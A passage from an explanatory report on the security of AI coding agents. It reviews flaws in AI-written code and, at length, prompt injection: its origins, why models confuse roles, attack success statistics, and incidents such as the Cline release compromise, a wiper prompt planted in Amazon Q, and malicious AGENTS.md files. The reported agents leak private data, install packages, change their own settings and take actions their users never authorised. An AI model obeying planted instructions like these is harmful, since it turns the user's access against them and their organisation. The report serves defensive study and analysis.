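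Asking for a review therefore looks worthwhile, but the researchers asked only about code they already knew to be vulnerable. The result doesn't show how often an agent would report bugs in sound code. If it did so too often, developers would stop reading its reviews.

When the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way, it cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of its answers. The experiment supports this explanation, since it had already shown that changing the neighbouring code changed the result. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence on their own, as were the confessions that followed the deleted databases.

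A copied flaw can be copied again. Sun and colleagues studied only one step of this process, so it is still unknown how quickly flaws build up over years of agents' work. They advise fixing known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work in the same project.

### Flaws in published software

Flaws from AI-written code have also reached software that people use. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for published vulnerabilities that began in code written by an AI tool. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it linked 78 to such tools, 43 of them high or critical in severity. One, linked to Claude Code, was in an application called MyTube and let someone gain administrator rights without logging in.

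The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Growing use of coding agents could explain the rise.

The 78 cases are under 0.2% of the 46,831 security advisories that the project had scanned, but this is not AI tools' share of all flaws, because the other advisories are those where the team could not detect AI involvement. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, made this point when the count stood at 74, as The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reported. OpenClaw, for instance, has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most traces of AI had been removed from the code. The count could also include false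 positives, since a language model checks the cases and the project's site carries a warning about mistakes.

CVE records mostly cover software that other people install, so they seldom include a small company's own website. Zhao and colleagues cite reports of AI-built applications that exposed secret keys in plain text or had faulty logins, some of which attackers had already exploited. The user complaints that Al Hasan and Biswas gathered also describe insecure code. These reports show that accidental flaws get past developers and into real use, but like the incident catalogues, they don't show how often.

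### Whether people write safer code

People also write vulnerable code, but SusVibes can't show whether agents write safer code than they do, because Zhao and colleagues selected only features that people had first written insecurely. The original human version of each feature fails the security tests by design, so people would score zero where Fable 5.1 scored 36.9%. A benchmark built from agents' past mistakes would favour people in the same way. SecRepoBench and the C and C++ tasks in the propagation study have this bias too. BaxBench does not, because its creators designed the tasks from scratch, but its published scores cover only models.

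In a 2023 Stanford study, developers who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who did not, and were more confident that it was secure, according to The AI Downside. Those assistants were far weaker than today's agents, and a person was still writing the program. The finding about confidence may still apply more than the one about security, since polished code is still easy to trust.

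A fair comparison would take a random sample of ordinary programming tasks, give them to agents and professional developers on equal terms, and run the same exploits against both sets of code. None of these benchmarks does that, so the claim that agents write less secure code than people is neither proven nor disproven.

Even if agents and people made flaws at the same rate, a company that used agents to ship twice as many features would ship about twice as many flaws. Sun and colleagues cite Google's figure that agents generate 75% of its new code, and note that developers are reviewing a shrinking share of agents' changes. Agents also let people with no training in programming publish applications. If one of those people would otherwise have built nothing, every flaw in their application is an additional one.

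## Why prompt injection works

An agent that otherwise works well can still cause harm if an attacker gets instructions into its context. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in material that the agent reads later, such as a web page, an email or a comment in source code.

### Origins and definitions

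In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate text that contained an instruction. The model followed the instruction instead of translating it. The next day, Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He argued that it was a security flaw, because developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to post threats against the president.

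The attacker in those cases used the program directly, but *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this wasn't necessary. Text invisible to human readers of a web page could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, when a user opened the page. Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection. The harms they listed included data theft, fraud, false summaries, loss of service and messages that spread themselves from one email assistant to the next.

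Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection. A user who jailbreaks a model is trying to get past its maker's rules, for example to obtain dangerous information, whereas the user is usually the victim of an indirect injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the attack defeats the intentions of the model's designer or those of the user. Direct injection is harder to classify. Willison's first examples of prompt injection were all direct, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as coming from a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

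Indirect injection is the main concern for someone running a coding agent on their own machine. They already control the agent, so they have little to gain by tricking it, but a stranger can trick it through the text it reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often dismiss prompt injection as the model maker's problem.

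### One sequence of tokens

The harness combines the standing instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens. It labels each part with a role, such as user or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. However, nothing forces the model to treat tool output purely as information. The model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so a sentence in a downloaded file can influence the next command just as a sentence from the user can.

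Application developers often add their own markers around untrusted text. Attackers can include the same markers in their text, as Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out (quoted in Willison, 2025). The role labels are harder to forge because the model's provider controls them, but models don't rely on them consistently.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a model assigns to text. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical web text under five different role labels, so that only the label could distinguish the examples. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probes rated how strongly the model represented its reasoning as its own. The average score was 85% with the correct labels, 83%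 with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The labels made almost no difference because the writing style was enough to identify the text as reasoning.

The same confusion predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes found the least confusion and 70% where they found the most. That is only a correlation, but in a separate test Ye and colleagues changed the style directly. Planted text that imitated a trusted source succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded it to keep the argument but remove the style, the rate fell to 10%. Newer models may distinguish the roles better, but these results show that labelling text with its role is not enough to make a model treat it accordingly.

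### Why prompts have no placeholder

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which also occurs when a program joins trusted and untrusted text. The placeholder fixed the online shop's order search by making it a parameterised query.

Willison hoped that language models would get separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs and still followed instructions placed in the data input. By April 2023, Willison thought that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

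SQL has a strict grammar, which lets the database separate commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that natural language has no such grammar. "Delete the old backups" looks the same in a user's request, a manual and an attack.

An agent also needs to act on some of what it reads, whereas a database can store an email address without interpreting it. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a package usually wants it to follow the package's installation instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction outside the user's message would be much safer, but it could do far less.

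In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead security teams. He argues that a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers try to add that distinction afterwards with training, filters and markers. A team that expects a complete fix, like parameterised queries for SQL injection, may trust a product that only reduces the risk.

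David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to their software in much the same way.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Suppose a stranger can file bug reports for the online shop's software but cannot change its code, while the developer's agent can do both. If the agent reads a report and follows a command hidden in it, the stranger has in effect used the developer's access. The operating system allows the command because it comes from an authorised program.

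Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check the requester's permissions before it acts. This is difficult with a language model because its next command may depend on text from several people, and nothing reliably records whose text led to it. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for an attacker who can use every tool the model can.

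He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This suits an assistant that summarises emails from strangers. But a coding agent reads strangers' code and documentation in many of its tasks, so a strict version of the rule would often leave it unable to edit the project. Designs such as CaMeL instead restrict what the agent can do with particular pieces of data.

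### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A coding agent may have all three, because it can read source code and keys, open web pages, and make network requests from the shell. Even loading an image can send data out, because the image's URL can contain the stolen text.

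Willison advises removing at least one of the three parts of the "lethal trifecta", and he considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest to restrict. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he gives the example of Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests but doesn't stop malicious instructions from reaching the model.

The trifecta describes theft, but an agent with a shell can do other kinds of harm without all three capabilities. The attacker needs only a way to influence the agent and a damaging action that the agent can take. If an agent works in a sandbox without network access, on a project that contains no secrets, instructions planted in a package's documentation could still make it delete uncommitted work. They could also make it remove a permission check from the shop's code, and the developer would then publish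 the flaw in the next release.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls these two requirements a source and a sink. The source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an agent with a shell, almost any command that changes something could be a sink.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of an attack that stole no private data. A user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

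Cutting off the agent's network access protects secrets but leaves the project exposed to sabotage. The protections against accidental deletion also help with this, because a backup the agent can't reach can restore the files whether the deletion was a mistake or an attack.

### Measuring the risk

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Testers have to define success precisely. In one test, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to an outside server. Merely distracting the agent from its task would have counted as a failure.

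Whether an injection works also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed attack comes from an existing list, perhaps written for a different model, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. An adaptive attacker can try many versions and improve the ones that come closest to working.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection using adaptive attacks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences marked or repeated the trusted part of the prompt to emphasise it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for attacks raised that to over 95%.

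Those figures show what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, not the share of malicious web pages that would work. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and some of their methods needed access to the model's internal workings. Someone attacking a commercial service might have less information and could be noticed after repeated failures, which is why David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls.

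A newer test shows how much the attacker's effort matters. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tried to make an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 send messages its user had not authorised. Their standard emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. They then gave an attacking model the assistant's instructions and let it revise its emails after each failure. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, and repeated revision raised the success rate to 96.7%.

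Attacks may still succeed occasionally even when none succeed in testing. Anthropic commissioned tests of Claude Code's auto mode that ran 72 scenarios ten times each against its latest models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario had a lot in common, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, raises a similar concern about large collections of attacks, which may contain one attack repeated many times.

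Neither limit covers attacks unlike those in the test. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a new attack on auto mode with Claude Opus 5. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that the attack worked in 10 of 15 runs across three versions. The sample is small, but it shows that the zero result did not apply to every attack.

### Repeated attempts

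An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. This is why Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in security.

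The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of agents fall for an attack every time and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times on one randomly chosen agent is no more likely to succeed than one who tries once.

Real results fall between these two cases. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces attack success rates for one attempt and for up to 15. One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula therefore predicts about 38% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20%. For Claude Opus 5, the rate for one attempt was 0.2%, which predicts about 3% for 15, and the measured rate was 2%. The measured rates were probably lower because some test cases were much easier to attack than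 others, so repeating an attempt on a difficult one added little.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures increases p with each attempt. An attacker can target many agents instead of trying the same one repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, the expected number of victims is 20. This expected number is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but the actual number could vary widely if all the agents use the same model.

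### Whether better models can solve it

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In 2026, it predicted that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person. Both can be true, because a model could be fooled less often than people are and still be fooled sometimes. The dispute over whether prompt injection can be solved is partly about whether "solved" means no successful attacks or few enough that users can accept the risk.

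The best argument that better models could resist prompt injection is that people manage without a built-in boundary between instructions and data. A competent accountant who receives an invoice marked "pay immediately" considers who sent it, what the company ordered and whether the request makes sense before paying. A model could use similar judgement. If a user asks it to fix a test and a code comment contains an instruction to upload the company's keys, the model could recognise the attack because uploading keys has nothing to do with fixing the test.

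Some evidence suggests that newer models resist prompt injection better. In figures that Schneier reproduces, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested models on emails that contained one authorised and one unauthorised request, with no attempt to deceive. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 in 34%. An explicit rule from the user reduced these rates to 12% and zero respectively.

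The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with people because the weakness comes from the design of language models, not from inattention or misplaced trust. Models with this weakness could still have a very low error rate. A more serious difference from people is that many users run copies of the same model, so an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them. Attacks can also transfer between different models. The best emails written to deceive Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

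The case that better models can only reduce the problem includes a mathematical argument by Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider the best possible guess at whether part of a model's internal activity came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two sources are equally likely, the chance of a wrong guess is:

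(1 − TV)/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of activity differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best guess would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that no model of this kind can guarantee perfect protection.

The proof is less decisive than it sounds. A word starts with the same internal representation whether the user or an attacker wrote it, so the representations of trusted and untrusted text must overlap at that stage. But models then combine each word with its context, and the proof assumes, without showing, that the representations still overlap after this step. It also sets no minimum for the overlap, so the error could be tiny. The proof does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which other software decides which tool calls to allow.

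Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a better argument, which doesn't depend on how the model works. Suppose an email asks an agent to issue a refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real or an attacker may have invented it, but everything the agent can check is the same in both cases. The agent must therefore issue the refund with the same probability, q, in both. It carries out the attack with probability q and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − q, so an agent that blocks 90% of the forgeries also blocks 90% of the real approvals. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it would still lack the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

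The agent can escape this trade-off by getting more evidence, for example by asking the user, verifying a digital signature or looking up the approval in a company record. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable cases will always exist. Their email attacks are also poor examples of such cases. Many of them quoted a forged message from the user, which the agent should have treated as a claim by the sender, and a better model could do so.

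Some malicious instructions are harder for coding agents to detect because they look routine. Willison imagines a package whose documentation includes an instruction to run a helper program before the tests. Legitimate packages include such instructions too, so the agent cannot tell from the wording whether the helper is malicious. It could read the helper's code or run it in a sandbox, but each check takes time and could miss something. Better models should therefore prevent most attacks that clearly conflict with the user's task, but be less effective against false claims that fit the task.

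OpenAI is optimistic about future models but still plans for some attacks to succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its payment system limits how much the worker can give away.

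## How injected instructions reach coding agents

To inject instructions, an attacker needs to write somewhere the agent will read. On a public project, filing a bug report may be enough. Other places are harder to write to, but the agent may give text there more weight. The table includes both researchers' demonstrations and real attacks.

| Where the text is | Who can write it | When the agent reads it | A documented result |
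|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account | When a developer asks, or automatically when the text arrives | Private data posted in public |
| Web documentation | Whoever controls the site | While looking up how to do something | A stranger's package installed |
| Files in the project | Contributors and the authors of dependencies | When a search or task leads to the file | Commands run without the user's approval |
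| Project memory files | Anyone who can get a file into the folder where the agent starts | At the start of every session | The agent's own settings changed |
| The agent's own software | Its maker, or someone who breaks into the release process | When the software runs | Instructions to delete files shipped to users |

### Issues, pull requests and automated workflows

Popular projects get more issues than their maintainers can read, so some have an agent sort them. The agent often runs in a workflow, a job that GitHub starts automatically in response to events such as a new issue. A stranger can then start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent reads what the stranger wrote. Nobody monitors the run, and the job may have access to secret keys.

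*GitLost*, by Levi, describes how the security company Noma tricked an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An issue in an organisation's public repository (a project's store of code and history) could make the agent fetch data from the organisation's private repositories. The agent then posted the data as a public comment, according to *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026). The attack worked where the agent could read all of the organisation's repositories. An agent with access to only the public repository would have had no private data to post. Cross found no confirmed case of a real attacker using this method.

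*Security Flaw in Claude Code Illustrates the Risk of AI* reports that Dor Edry and Amit Eliahu of Microsoft found a flaw in the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub workflows. Text in an issue or pull request could get the agent to read secrets from the machine running the job, including the key for the project's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets*.

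In June, *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described another flaw in the same product, which could have let an attacker take over any repository that used it, including Anthropic's own. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*, one variant exploited the delay between a workflow starting and Claude reading the issue. Checking that a trusted person opened the issue is therefore not enough, because the text may have changed since. RyotaK adds that attackers had already exploited variants of these misconfigurations.

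### The Cline release, February 2026

Cline is a coding agent whose developers added a workflow on 21 December 2025 that used Claude to sort GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that this effectively gave every GitHub user shell access.

The sorting workflow had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the keys for publishing new versions. A cache stores files that jobs reuse to save time. Someone who controlled the sorting workflow could therefore plant files in the cache and get the keys through the release job.

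The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026. According to the timeline in Bargury (2026), *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Khan tried to reach Cline three more times before going public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Staff missed the mistake because the management page they checked listed no active keys.

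On 17 February, someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in its number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the personal-assistant agent. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. By then it had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Download counts can include repeats and automated builds, so the number of affected machines may be lower than the 4,000 in the title.

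Cline described the impact as low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody's data was taken. Bargury rightly rejects the low severity rating. Users had a second agent installed without their consent, and the same key could have published malware just as easily.

The issue title probably played a part in the attack, but this is unproven. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained an injection copied from Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public repository, where the attacker apparently found them before Khan's announcement. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the key. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably hunting for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, because the attacker's account had been testing another company's workflows the day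 before.

Cline has stopped using AI to sort issues, and its release jobs no longer use the cache. It has also replaced its permanent npm keys with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run and version of the source code. It now also tests that revoked keys no longer work. That test would have prevented the February release even after a successful injection.

### Web documentation

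Agents often look up how to install or use software. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to help AI agents read their contents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. On 120 of them, about 2%, the llms.txt files referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Possible reasons include renamed packages, copying errors and documentation made up by a language model.

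The researchers registered some of the missing names and uploaded harmless packages that sent a report when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The tools that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

The agents in this experiment followed a company's genuine documentation, so an attacker would have had to supply only the package, without writing a malicious instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious text would not have flagged the documentation. Site owners can help prevent this by checking that every name in their documentation exists and belongs to the right party. A team that uses agents could restrict installations to packages it has already approved, though this would cause some delay whenever it needs a new one.

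### Files in the project

An agent working on a project may open dozens of files, including commented code, manuals and test data. Some of these files come from outside contributors or dependencies. A developer may also download a stranger's whole project to try it.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) responded to blog posts about prompt injection in two of Amazon's coding products. If the agent accessed a malicious file while the user had a chat session open, the product could run certain commands without asking for confirmation. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise what was happening, so a person viewing the file might not notice anything unusual.

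eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration on Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. It showed that even a repository that looks clean can lead an agent to give an attacker remote control of the developer's machine. Reading through a project before opening it with an agent is therefore worthwhile but unreliable. It is safer to open an unfamiliar project in a sandbox that contains no credentials.

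### Project memory files

A memory file holds standing instructions for agents, such as how to run a project's tests. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and many other agents use AGENTS.md. The harness loads the file at the start of every session, so an attacker who adds instructions to it doesn't have to rely on the agent finding them. The model also receives the file as project guidance, which gives the text more authority than a code comment.

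Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a real attack that used one such file. An agent was working in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, where an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to install a known malicious package. The company's monitoring software blocked the agent's attempt to install it before any code ran. The report mentions no other victim.

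Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security built a demonstration in which a web page saved such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but it has no evidence that this happened to the customer. Marc David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default but show a download notification, while Brave asks first.

When Forever Security ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine, Codex changed its own settings so that the attacker's commands would run again in later sessions, whatever folder the user opened. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. The company tested Claude Code with a memory file it wrote itself, which obtained a login token in about half of the tests. These figures come from Forever Security, which sells protection against such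 attacks. It is also unclear what the original attack would have achieved, because the package belongs to a campaign against Windows computers, while the file used a macOS feature to install it.

By 26 October, the npm registry had replaced the package with a security notice. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow its memory file. Their products could still ask the user before loading a memory file for the first time, at least in a folder that websites can write to. Asking once per new file would cause much less approval fatigue than asking before every command. Until they do, Marc David advises never starting an agent in the Downloads folder.

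### Malicious memory files and insecure code

A memory file can also influence the code an agent writes, which would be harder to notice than a strange installation. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 36 C and C++ tasks from SecRepoBench, three for each of 12 CWE classes.

For each class, the researchers wrote two malicious memory files, one moderate and one forceful, that presented removing safety checks as ordinary engineering advice and didn't mention security. Each agent did each task three times, once without a memory file, once with the moderate file and once with the forceful one. The developer made the same harmless request in every session.

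The agents were Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the open-source harness OpenCode running either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A solution counted as secure if it compiled and passed the benchmark's security test, and as functional if it passed all the developers' tests that the official fix passes.

The files had no consistent effect on security. Compared with no file, the share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. In every condition, between 80% and 92% of solutions were functional. The researchers could also compare 204 pairs of solutions that the same agent wrote for the same task, with and without a malicious file. In 174 pairs, both solutions were secure or both were insecure. In the other 30, the secure solution was the one written with the file 15 times, which is the even split expected by chance.

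The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers estimated that a change of fewer than six of the 36 tasks, or 17 percentage points, could be chance. Each agent did each task only once per condition, and six of Qwen's tasks dropped out, mostly because of timeouts. The test would probably have detected an effect as large as the 35-point gap that Sun and colleagues found between secure and insecure surrounding code. Agents may therefore copy the code around them more readily than they follow written advice to leave out checks, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

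The researchers measured only the code and did not test whether a memory file could also make the agents run commands or leak secrets. Forever Security's tests suggest that it can.

The agents differed in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out checks following instructions in the file, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. Its solution to that task was secure without the file and insecure with it, but a developer who read the message would have known about the problem.

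The file appeared often in Qwen's and DeepSeek's reasoning but rarely in their final messages. DeepSeek's reasoning described the forceful file as an attack in a third of its sessions, but never the moderate one. Claude Code never described either file as an attack, but its logs contain only summaries of its reasoning, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In 18 sessions, the reasoning described the file as an attack. Three of these sessions produced less secure code than the same task without a file, and two produced more secure code. In one of the three, DeepSeek rejected the file as hostile in its reasoning but still wrote insecure code. Only four of the 18 final messages mentioned the file.

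Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that every agent name the memory files that influenced its work, and that developers review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code. Naming the files would be easy, since the harness already records which ones it loaded. The harness could add that list to the final message itself, so the developer wouldn't have to rely on the model to include it.

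### The prompt shipped in Amazon Q, July 2025

An attacker who can change the agent's own software doesn't need the user to open a hostile project or page. One attacker did this to Amazon Q, a coding assistant that developers install as a VS Code editor extension. The extension's source code is public, and its build system had a GitHub key with more access than necessary. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used that key to add malicious code to the project, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it.

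AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the planted prompt told Amazon Q to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, including stored data, virtual machines and user accounts. The malicious version had already reached the public, but AWS found that the attacker's syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems.

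SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the release of version 1.84.0 to 17 July, four days after the attacker reportedly submitted the first change. It also reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that figure covers the whole period since launch, so it does not show how many people received version 1.84.0. AWS replaced the key, removed the code, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0.

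The attacker in the Amazon Q case used an ordinary access fault to plant a harmful prompt in the release. The attacker who planted an ordinary installation script in Cline probably got in through a prompt injection. A model that resisted every injection would probably have kept the attacker out of Cline, but it would not have prevented the change to Amazon's release. Tighter limits on keys would have helped in both cases.

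### Why demonstrations outnumber known harm

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection many times, but it caused very little of the real harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued. Some demonstrations sound like real attacks. In June 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. A paper about the leak has "real-world exploit" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues list the leak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

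Part of the gap exists because researchers usually report a flaw privately first, so the company can fix it before criminals learn about it, as Anthropic did with the flaw that Microsoft found. Cline's case shows what can happen when a company doesn't respond.

Another explanation is that few attackers have needed prompt injection so far. Criminals already target developers' accounts and automated workflows in other ways. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories and steal cloud credentials, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. An attacker with thousands of stolen accounts has little reason to spend time trying to deceive a model that might refuse. Attackers could quickly turn to prompt injection if the older methods stop working or more workflows give agents valuable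 credentials.

Newer models also resist some attacks. In February 2026, an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw probed workflows at Microsoft, Datadog and other organisations. The Next Web reports that it planted instructions in a configuration file for a Claude-based code reviewer, and that Claude detected the attempt. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, all five models caused harm less often when the original incident was a prompt injection than when it involved no attacker.

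Models' resistance to prompt injection is unlikely to be the main reason for the small number of harmful cases, though. The catalogue goes back to January 2025, when models were easier to deceive, but it contains only two cases of real harm from prompt injection. The agents that installed packages from company documentation also showed that models can't easily resist an instruction that looks legitimate.

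The hardest explanation to test is that thefts go unnoticed or unreported. A stolen key still works for its owner, so its theft is easier to miss than a deleted database. If Bargury is right about when the attacker stole Cline's key, nearly three weeks passed before its use revealed the theft. If the attacker had only kept or sold the key, Cline might never have found out. A company that discovers misuse may be unable to tell whether the key leaked through an agent, and may prefer not to publish what happened.

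Vendors don't always disclose flaws in their agents. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that text in pull requests and comments could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies paid bounties, but none issued a public advisory or requested a CVE record, according to *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* (VibecodedThis). Customers therefore had no official notice telling them to check their logs for signs of an attack, though none of this shows that anyone exploited the flaws.

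The catalogues include only events that have a source, so they cannot show how much theft goes unseen. Kumar and colleagues set aside another 52 leads for which they could retrieve no supporting evidence. Much of the gap probably exists because attackers have easier options, but the evidence is too weak to treat the low victim count as a measure of safety. Companies could get better evidence by placing fake keys where their agents can read them and recording any attempt to use one. If only the agent could read a key, its use would also show where the leak began.

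## Training models and filtering text against prompt injection

Strangers can write in many of the places an agent reads, so developers also try to make the agent recognise injected instructions. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to give it less authority, or have a classifier screen it. These defences reduce the share of attacks that work, but none is guaranteed to stop every attack, because all of them depend on a model correctly judging text that an attacker wrote.

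### Marking untrusted text

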